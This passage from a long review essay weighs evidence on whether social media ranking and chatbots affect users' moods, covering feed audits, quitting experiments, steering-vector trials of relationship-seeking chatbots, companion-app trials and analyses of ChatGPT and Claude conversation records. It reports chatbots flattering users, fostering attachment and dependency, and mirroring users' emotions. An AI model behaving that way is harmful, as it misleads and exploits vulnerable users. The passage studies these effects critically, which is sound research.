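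Labeling search results can also weaken the loop. When Kelly and Sharot put labels ranging from "feel better" to "feel worse" beside results, people chose fewer negative pages than a group without labels did. The researchers don't recommend using these labels alone, because unpleasant information, such as the link between smoking and cancer, can save lives.

### What engagement ranking selects

It is easier to test whether real feeds favour emotional material than whether they change moods. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, based on predictions of what the user would engage with. The other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.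 Users read all the tweets in random order and rated how each one made them feel.

Tweets from the engagement feed made readers feel more of all four emotions in the survey. Anger rose by 0.27 standard deviations, anxiety and happiness by 0.12 each, and sadness by 0.09. Among political tweets, anger rose by 0.37. So the ranking favoured tweets that stirred people up more than tweets that made them sad, although the survey had no direct question about arousal.

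Milli and colleagues had expected readers of the engagement feed to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and that people return when they feel good. The results contradicted this prediction for every emotion except happiness. Twitter's own experiments had already shown that engagement ranking kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed, so a feed can apparently hold people's attention while making them angrier.

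The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that user had rated. These tweets made readers happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement feed did. The comparison is less informative than it looks because users rated how a tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see it at the same time, so a tweet that had just annoyed them was likely to be left out. The third feed also contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents, so a developer who trained a feed on these preferences might calm users partly by showing them less disagreement.

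The audit isolates the effect of tweet selection very well, because the same person judged both feeds on the same day. But it measured reactions to single tweets, with the two feeds mixed together, so it could not show how a whole session in one feed affects mood. The ranking algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them.

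### Leaving a platform

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest and largest test of quitting social media. A large team of academics and Meta researchers studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users in the weeks before the 2020 US election. They offered about a quarter of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so both groups knew they were in a study about quitting. The comparison between the groups covers the other five weeks.

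Afterwards, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. An index of the three improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Instagram result is less certain because it no longer met the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 improving by one step on the answer scale, for instance from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Allcott and colleagues cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations for psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness.

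People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day but cut their total app use by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all the time they had spent on it with other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with whatever people used instead, which included TikTok, YouTube and other services with feeds. If most feeds affect mood in similar ways, this comparison would miss much of feeds' effect on mood.

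### Changing the ranking and keeping the platform

If people's mood improves after they quit a platform, that doesn't show that its ranking had been lowering their mood. People who leave Instagram lose the ranking, but also their friends' holiday photos, the advertisements, the arguments and the messages from strangers. The same photos in chronological order might make them just as unhappy. To test a ranking rule, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change only what the rule selects.

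Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did this for six months around the 2024 US election. They recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, and installed a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds before they saw them. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking, and the others had one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
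- doing the same while moving down insults and outrage;
- replacing political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing them with posts likely to appeal to both parties;
- adding news from reliable outlets.

The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties but had no detectable effect on well-being, which the researchers measured with five questions about feeling cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life. The average effect on well-being was −0.003 standard deviations, with a plausible range from about −0.04 to 0.03. That range excludes an improvement as large as the one from leaving Facebook.

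The null result is only limited evidence against the worry about feeds. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the control group spent about 51 minutes a day on Facebook's phone app alone. The five rules were also designed mainly to reduce political hostility or inform people, not to improve mood, and none responded to how a user felt. The result suggests that making a small part of someone's feed kinder or more informative won't noticeably change their general well-being, but a feed that stopped following a person's low moods might still change it.

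With some of the changes, users reported slightly fewer good experiences and slightly more bad ones on the platforms, mostly when the feed added news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The researchers also asked inside the feed whether reading it that day had made people angry, sad or disgusted. They found no clear effect, but few people answered.

The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether platforms must stir people up to keep them. Under the alternative rankings, users spent less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 0.3 minutes a day more on X, up from an average of about 3 minutes.

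### What an average can hide

If leaving Facebook improves mood by 0.060 standard deviations on average, everyone may have improved a little. But the average would be the same if 6 percent of people improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed, or if a fifth improved by half a standard deviation and everyone else got worse by 0.05. Some people might well be lonelier without Facebook. The worry that feeds prolong low moods is mainly about a minority, much like the few simulated users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to treat differently, so an average can't show whether the worry is justified.

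Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24, and by less than half as much in every other age and sex group. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

A more direct test is whether quitting helps people who were already unhappy the most, as it should if feeds hold people in low moods. Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in benefit between people who began above and below the median on the emotional index, although an earlier, smaller experiment by some of the same researchers found larger benefits for people who started out worse. The newer result counts against a large effect on unhappy users in general, but it doesn't exclude a strong effect on a few. If 2 percent of users were stuck in a low mood, they would make up at most about 4 percent of the lower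 half.

### Feeds that remember a bad month

Some young people say this happens to them. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 27 people in the UK aged 14 to 19 about screenshots from their own TikTok and Instagram feeds. One 19-year-old described opening Instagram for a break when she felt low and pausing on a few videos that reflected her mood, "and then it just spirals". The loop could also be positive, with comforting videos bringing more comfort and a sense of belonging.

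Many participants knew how the feeds worked but still struggled to change them. Marking videos as "not interested" worked slowly and unreliably, and posting an angry comment could lead to more of the content that had provoked it. Some said they kept seeing videos linked to a past difficulty after their circumstances had changed.

That last observation matters because a feed may remember a low mood for longer than the person does. Suppose, in another invented example, that the tone of a feed, f, is a slow average of the user's past moods, and that the mood follows the same kind of rule as before:

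next m = 0.6m + 0.2f

next f = 0.9f + 0.1m

Without a feed, a user who starts one point below baseline recovers almost fully after ten steps. With the feed, the user is still 0.09 points below baseline after ten steps and 0.06 after twenty. If the feed mirrored the user's mood immediately, at g = 1, the user would be 0.11 points below baseline after ten steps but only 0.01 after twenty. The feed's memory therefore makes its effect smaller at first but much longer-lasting.

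A recommender feed could also carry a low mood into the next day. Lücke and colleagues' estimates imply that most of an evening's low mood fades by morning, but the app still has a record of what the person watched. When they open it the next day, recommendations based on that record can bring back some of the mood. This would make a bad spell last longer even if the person's emotional baseline never changed.

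The interviews are good evidence of what these feeds are like to use, but not of how often this happens or what caused it. The participants volunteered, and Winstone and colleagues did not systematically record their mental health. Participants also couldn't compare their feed with the one they would have had in a better mood. A teenager who feels low for a month will probably watch sad videos throughout and may blame the feed for a mood that would have lasted anyway.

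Researchers can use controlled accounts to check the parts of these stories that concern the feed. Amnesty International's three accounts in France showed how quickly TikTok's feed can fill with videos about mental health. Winstone and colleagues also cite audit research suggesting that recommenders may be able to infer a young user's age and signs of vulnerability from behaviour. To test the feed's memory, researchers would have to use an account to watch sad videos for a few weeks, switch to other subjects, and record how long the sad ones kept appearing. Such a test could measure the feed's memory, set at 0.9 in the invented example, but not its effect on a real person's mood, set at 0.2.

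### Whether feeds create a resting point

A shift in average mood is not enough to show a resting point, because people would also have to return to it after a disturbance. The quitting experiment is equally consistent with Facebook holding its users' mood slightly below where it would otherwise be and with Facebook annoying people a little every day without adapting to them. The survey came after participants could log back in and asked about the previous four weeks, so it can't show whether their moods returned to their old level once they resumed using Facebook.

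There is even less evidence that mood has two resting points, a good one and a bad one. That would require strong feedback, and the only feedback loop measured in the research cited here, in ordinary browsing, is very weak. Feeds with long memories could slow recovery without creating a second resting point. In the invented example, the user always returns to baseline eventually.

To a teenager in a bad month, slow recovery and a stable low mood might feel much the same, but they call for different remedies. If the feed's recommendation history is only slowing recovery, clearing it should speed recovery, and the improvement should last. If the person's own reactions maintain the low mood, a cleared feed would soon fill with the same videos again. A platform could test this by clearing the history of a random half of the users who report a low mood and following both halves for several weeks.

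## Randomized trials of chatbots over several weeks

Several research teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and had them talk regularly for two to six weeks, because a five-minute conversation can't show whether a chatbot changes how people feel from one week to the next. Random assignment removes selection from the comparison, since a person's mood doesn't influence which chatbot they get.

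The largest of these trials varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it tried to build a personal bond. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), some versions of the chatbot joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and gradually disclosed more about themselves, while others were cold and formal.

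### Setting the strength

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector, v, is another such list, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = activations + λv

The multiplier λ sets the strength of the vector v. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 Kirk and colleagues add one copy of v, and at −1 they subtract one. They trained v on nearly 16,000 examples, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the relationship-avoiding replies less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. Training did not change the underlying model, Meta's open Llama 3.1.

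Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a model to abandon them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered versions shifted by less than 0.25.

The vector also changed how much the model flattered people, with its score on sycophancy tests rising from 36.9 percent at λ = −1.5 to 88.6 percent at λ = 1.5. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but some of its results could still come from flattery rather than bonding. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, approval changed how people judged a dispute but a friendly tone didn't.

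### A month of conversations

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), either emotional or political topics, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. About 91 percent of those who had at least one conversation stayed to the end.

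Another 1,506 people had a single session, and about 87 percent of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Participants in both studies came from the same pool of volunteers, but they weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other. Comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are therefore weaker than comparisons within either study.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking strengths with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the month-long trial. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

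| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The difference fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Stable |
| Pleasantness of mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Mood fell slightly with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling that it understood the user | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
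| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

Only participants with emotional topics rated their mood before and after each conversation. The 2.53-point gain is the average difference in post-conversation mood between the two kinds of chatbot, adjusted for mood beforehand, so it doesn't show how much a conversation improved anyone's mood. Post-conversation mood fell by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking versions and by 0.04 with the others, though the smaller decline could be due to chance. If both trends were steady, the relationship-seeking versions' advantage would have shrunk from about 3.3 points in the first session to 1.8 in the twentieth. People seem to have got partly used to a small lift, and nothing suggests that it built up over time.

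Participants also filled in standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on either score. The estimate for emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05. That range excludes an average effect as large as the 0.060 that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook.

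People who had discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (range −0.11 to −0.01). But their emotional health was about the same as that of the single-session group, while the politics group's was better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking about personal problems did no damage but took the place of something more useful.

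I would not rely much on this result, because it is hard to explain why debating government policy with a chatbot would make anyone less depressed.

Participants also completed the final questionnaires in the same session as their last conversation, so those who had just discussed a personal problem may have answered with that problem in mind.

### Liking and wanting

Liking is enjoying an experience, and wanting is being driven to seek more of it. They usually go together, but research on addiction describes cases where they separate, such as a gambler who enjoys betting less and less but feels a stronger urge to do it. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this separation. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting by how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over.

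With relationship-seeking versions, liking fell on average while wanting rose. But wanting rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. A question about sadness at parting was no longer hypothetical by then, so the rise may reflect the end of the study more than a growing craving.

The researchers also estimated each person's own trends and sorted people by direction.

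| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0 percent of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. Wanting rose in about 68 percent of people and liking fell in about 41 percent, so 28 percent would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting mostly moved together. The classification also ignores how steep each trend was, so a slight rise counts as much as a sharp one.

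The comparison between chatbots is better evidence because the study assigned people to them at random. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version instead of political topics with a relationship-avoiding one. They call these figures the "number needed to harm", but feeling sad that a month of conversations has ended is not clearly a harm.

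At the end of the study, participants could finish immediately or spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, a choice intended as a behavioral measure of attachment. Forty-four percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were twice as high as after a single session. But relationship-seeking versions didn't draw significantly more goodbyes overall than relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people said goodbye to the coldest version. People who had used relationship-seeking versions did rate their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale.

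### Whether people kept using the chatbot

A smaller trial measured later use, for which stated intentions are a poor substitute. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. But a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group would usually miss any effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations, so this null result is much weaker evidence than Kirk and colleagues'.

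Four weeks after the trial, 22 percent of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had continued using it, compared with 62 percent of the word-game group. Six of 65 people were still using Replika, while 26 of 65 were still playing the games. These results suggest that a few weeks with a companion chatbot does not create a strong habit in most people, though it may in a minority. The researchers had also told these participants to use Replika, so the results may not apply to people who seek it out themselves.

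After one and two weeks, the Replika group also reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). The difference was gone by the third week. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but the questions covered only whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment. Participants could have given the same answers because the chatbot had encouraged them to see friends or because it had left them unsatisfied.

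### Why a moderate dose had the greatest pull

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking (about λ = 0.5) and were lower at the strongest level (λ = 1). The researchers suggest that strong displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they come from a machine. The trial tested only five levels, so it can't locate the peak precisely.

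This would give a developer who adjusts a chatbot's warmth to please users a reason to stop at a moderate level. But in this trial the moderate level also produced the most attachment, so users' dislike of excessive warmth doesn't protect them from becoming attached. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median model from 2025 matched λ = 0.28, below the peak, so a developer could still have improved its ratings by making it somewhat warmer.

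When developers collect ratings also matters. Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, so a developer who trains on first impressions will overestimate how much people value warmth after a month. Ratings from experienced users would correct some of this error, which fits Carroll and colleagues' point that a longer horizon can reveal the later downsides of influence. Rewarding return visits might not correct it if people come back to a chatbot they enjoy less than they used to.

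### The difference between assigned and chosen use

Another four-week trial shows how easily the way people choose to use a chatbot can be confused with an effect of the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Neither the text or voice format nor the type of topic significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or compulsive use.

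A March 2025 version of the paper reported small advantages for voice over text. That analysis compared people who used the chatbot for equal lengths of time, but whether they were assigned voice or text affected how long they used it. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Someone who types for six minutes is therefore probably a keener user, relative to their group, than someone who speaks for six minutes, so comparing the two undoes part of the randomization.

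People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever group they were assigned to. Participants chose how long to talk, and their average use ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the study, says that such correlations are not causal.

Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes the simplest kind of selection but not selection during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to the chatbot more and also finish the month lonelier, even if the chatbot has no effect or helps a little. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

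### A trial that found benefit

The clearest benefit comes from Flourish, an app that asks students how they feel and whose chatbot adjusts its tone and suggestions to their mood. It recommends activities such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested the app with 486 students at three American colleges, who either got it for six weeks or were put on a waiting list.

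By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive affect than the waiting group, and their loneliness fell faster. Negative affect, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. Of all the trials here, this one comes closest to testing an emotion-adaptive system over weeks, and its average effects were beneficial, contrary to the worry about such systems. This may be partly because Flourish is designed to send people back to friends and activities, whereas the makers of companion chatbots may have reasons to keep users talking.

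The evidence has several weaknesses. The waiting group got nothing, so some of the gain could come from taking part in a well-being programme or expecting to feel better. This is more plausible because students typically used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares. The last survey came at the end of the six weeks of access, so the trial can't show whether the improvement in mood would last without the app. It also can't show whether adapting to feelings mattered, because no group had a version that didn't adapt.

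*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks they texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry each day. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The human pairs had an advantage, however, because they had met briefly in person first, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out.

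### Changing what people want from each other

A chatbot may change what a person expects from other people without changing their mood. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this with 1,364 people in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). Some participants had twelve conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks, and the rest had none. The neutral chatbot makes this a fairer test of flattery than Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which the alternative chatbot always disapproved of the user.

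People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, but their general emotional well-being was no different. They were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent as much time with others as before. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice.

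Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge each other. In their analysis, satisfaction fell because participants felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people around them. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the fall itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not the feeling of being understood. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome of the trial.

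*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed Fang and colleagues' trial and found that daily conversations shifted people's preferences for discussing personal matters toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among people who used chatbots for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. That figure is weak evidence because the suggested activities included trying to befriend the chatbot, and a quarter of participants dropped out.

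These results fit a pattern that the mathematical models allow, in which preferences drift with exposure while mood keeps returning to its usual level. They also suggest that researchers who measure only mood could miss a chatbot's first effects.

### From four weeks to several years

Participants in these trials spent little time talking to chatbots. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 1.7 to 3.3 hours, and Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about 2.5 hours over the month. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening would pass either total within four days.

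The number of weeks matters as well as the number of hours. If a chatbot slowly moves a user's emotional baseline toward a new level, covering half of the remaining distance in a fixed time, the share of the eventual change that happens during a four-week trial depends on how long each halving takes.

| Time to cover half the distance | Share of the change after four weeks |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 94% |
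| 4 weeks | 50% |
| 6 months | 10% |
| 1 year | 5% |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is good evidence against a rapid average change in emotional health, but weak evidence against a slow one. If relationship-seeking eventually lowered emotional health by half a standard deviation, a large effect, but took six months to cause half of that drop, the drop after four weeks would be only 0.05 standard deviations. That is at the edge of the range that the trial couldn't exclude.

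Some of the measured changes happened quickly. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to see the chatbot as a tool or a friend within a week and then kept that view. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the shift in where people wanted to go for advice also appeared early and persisted. Four weeks would be long enough to detect a change in baselines if they behaved like these attitudes, but the trials don't show that they do.

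The fixed schedules also remove part of the feedback loop. Outside a trial, people can talk to a chatbot more when they feel low and stop when they feel better. Participants who must talk every weekday can at most vary how long they talk. The schedule makes the causal comparison clean, but it largely prevents users' moods from determining when they return, which is one way a system could come to favour low moods.

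People who choose a chatbot may also respond to it differently. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random. Only people who had preferred the AI rated it above the human, although its replies were equally empathetic to both groups. A trial that assigns everyone a chatbot mixes these groups, so it probably understates the appeal for people who would seek one out. Even so, after a five-minute assigned conversation, 70.1 percent of people who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human.

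OpenAI's usage records cover ordinary conversations, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links about a year of companion use to lower well-being, but in both cases people chose their use rather than being randomly assigned to it. A trial could combine chosen use with random assignment by recruiting people who already talk to a chatbot every day and paying a random half to stop for six weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. Participants' habits, and any shift in their baseline, would then have developed through ordinary use over months or years.

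An average could also hide harm to a few people, so several of the trials checked whether vulnerable participants fared worse. Cachia and colleagues found that the benefit did not differ significantly with participants' initial mental health. Ibrahim and colleagues found that effects were no larger in people with weaker social networks. Guingrich and Graziano found that vulnerable participants reported no greater effect on their social lives, though only 31 people in the Replika group counted as vulnerable. These results make it less likely that ordinary loneliness or low mood is enough to make an otherwise harmless chatbot harmful within a few weeks. They provide little evidence about people in a crisis, who are rare in samples of students and paid online volunteers.

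## Conversation records and audits of deployed chatbots

Records of real conversations include people whom trials rarely reach, such as those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day or during a crisis. They also show how chatbots behave in ordinary use, when no researcher has set the chatbot's tone. But people chose how to use these chatbots, so selection bias is again a problem.

### How closely companion chatbots follow their users

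*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) collected screenshots of chats that users had posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and other companion chatbots. An AI model that reads images transcribed them into more than 30,000 dialogues, with about 90 percent accuracy. Another program, trained on Reddit comments, scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions.

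To measure mirroring, the researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the mix of emotions in each user's message and the mix in the chatbot's reply. The score is 1 when the two mixes have the same proportions and 0 when they have no emotion in common. The average was 0.46. The researchers tested this average only against zero, which is a very easy test to pass because the scores are never negative. Two unrelated cheerful messages would also score as similar.

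A more informative test tracked both speakers' emotions through each dialogue. The emotions of users and their own chatbots changed together more closely than those of users and chatbots that the researchers had paired at random. The topic could explain part of this, since two speakers discussing a funeral may both sound sad even if neither is responding to the other.

Chu and colleagues also estimated how much a chatbot's score for each emotion rises when the user's score rises by one point.

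| Emotion | Rise in the chatbot's score | Chatbot's average compared with the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.33 | Higher |
| Love | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.19 | Higher |
| Sadness | 0.17 | Higher |
| Disgust | 0.12 | Lower |
| Anger | 0.11 | Lower |
| Fear | 0.09 | No clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.07 | No clear difference |

So these chatbots followed joy and affection more closely than distress. If the scores could stand in for mood and tone, the figure for sadness would correspond to mirroring of g = 0.17 in the earlier invented example, and the share of a disturbance left after one step would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63. The true figure for sadness may well be higher, because errors in scoring the users' messages weaken the measured link.

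In each dialogue, the researchers then looked at the first user message that scored above 0.5 for an emotion. For all eight emotions, the chatbot's next reply scored higher than the average chatbot reply. This comparison doesn't show that chatbots "amplify" emotional signals, as Chu and colleagues say, because a reply to an angry user can be angrier than the average reply and still much calmer than the user.

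People tend to share unusual chats. More than a quarter of the shared dialogues contained material that a moderation program flagged as extremely sexual, violent, harassing or related to self-harm, and jokes were the most common kind of response to such posts. The dialogues were also short, with a median of five turns. Users were the first to strongly express seven of the eight emotions, which suggests that they usually set the tone. But a screenshot can start partway through a conversation, so an earlier chatbot reply may have triggered the emotion.

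The study is good evidence that deployed companion chatbots detect emotional tone and respond to it, at least in the chats people share. It didn't follow individual users from one conversation to the next, so it doesn't show whether their feelings changed beyond the moment. It also gives reason to expect selection, meaning that many of these users may have been struggling before they started using the app. Of the links that forums about AI companions had with other forums through shared members, 41 percent led to mental health forums and 25 percent to forums about human relationships.

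### How rare emotional conversations are

Chatbot companies have records of whole conversations, including unremarkable ones. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text. A language model first checked each conversation for five broad themes, such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. If it found one, it then answered narrower questions, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers kept only these answers, linked to an internal identifier for each user.

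The vast majority of the conversations contained no sign of empathy, affection or support, according to the MIT Media Lab, which worked on the study with OpenAI. Phang and colleagues then focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the chatbot aloud. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers for such signs. The signs appeared regularly only among the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

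In an earlier sample, most signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. The joint trial assigned people to voice or text, and the researchers found no clear evidence that voice made conversations more emotional. They concluded that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. Someone with only the usage records could easily have mistaken this selection for an emotional shift caused by voice.

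The researchers also followed the heavy users for up to three months. The share of emotional conversations stayed flat or fell for most of them and rose for a minority. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT steadily draws the typical heavy user into more emotional talk. But people entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature, so we would expect some decline afterwards even if the chatbot had no effect. We also can't tell from the records whether the rises came from the chatbot or from something in the person's life, such as a bereavement.

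OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which the technology newsletter Platformer calculated was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that an update had cut replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. This figure measures only the replies, so it doesn't show whether users felt better or became less attached.

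### Users' tone from start to finish

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closer to measuring a change in users. It covers about 4.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from two weeks in April 2025. Anthropic classed 2.9 percent of them as affective, meaning the person came with an emotional or psychological need. Most of these were requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 percent of all conversations.

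Anthropic had a language model rate the sentiment of users' messages from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), then compared the first three messages with the last three in each conversation where the user sent at least six. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began, whether they had come for coaching, counselling, companionship or relationship advice. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

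Anthropic describes the absence of clear negative spirals as reassuring. That is fair for single conversations, but a chatbot can do harm without causing a spiral. For example, one that kept a sad user equally sad would produce a score of no change. The sample also contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so it can't show whether a user's mood declined slightly from week to week.

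### Why the tone of a message is a weak measure of feeling

Suppose a user feels equally bad throughout a conversation. The program rates their first three messages, which describe a breakup, at −0.5, and the next three, which ask how to divide the furniture, at 0. The measured improvement is half a point, a quarter of the scale, although the user feels no better. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that conversations may naturally move from stating a problem to discussing it in more neutral language. People also tend to say thank you at the end, which may raise the final rating.

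The program can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports that the program correctly classified 67.6 percent of a set of tweets as positive, negative or neutral, close to the best published result of 73.4 percent. Random mistakes largely cancel out over tens of thousands of conversations, but an error that depends on the stage of the conversation doesn't, because it pushes every comparison in the same direction.

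Even a perfectly accurate program would have measured the wrong thing for this purpose, because Anthropic instructed it to rate only the emotion a message expresses and to ignore the subject. The instructions give "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. This rule is consistent as a measure of tone, but someone who writes such a message might be in serious danger. Anthropic also instructed the program to rate messages with no clear emotional signals as neutral, so a person who types short, flat sentences to a chatbot every evening might count as neutral for two months.

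Politeness can also lead people to answer a warm chatbot warmly when they feel no better, as probably happened with Jaques and colleagues' cheerful bot. Developers could therefore see the tone of messages improve even though users' moods had not.

Records are more reliable evidence of what the chatbot does. Anthropic later took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which different people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier measured sycophancy by checking whether Claude held its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. According to results quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. People often bring up relationships when they are upset. The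 records don't show whether the sycophancy affected people as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### Replies to a goodbye

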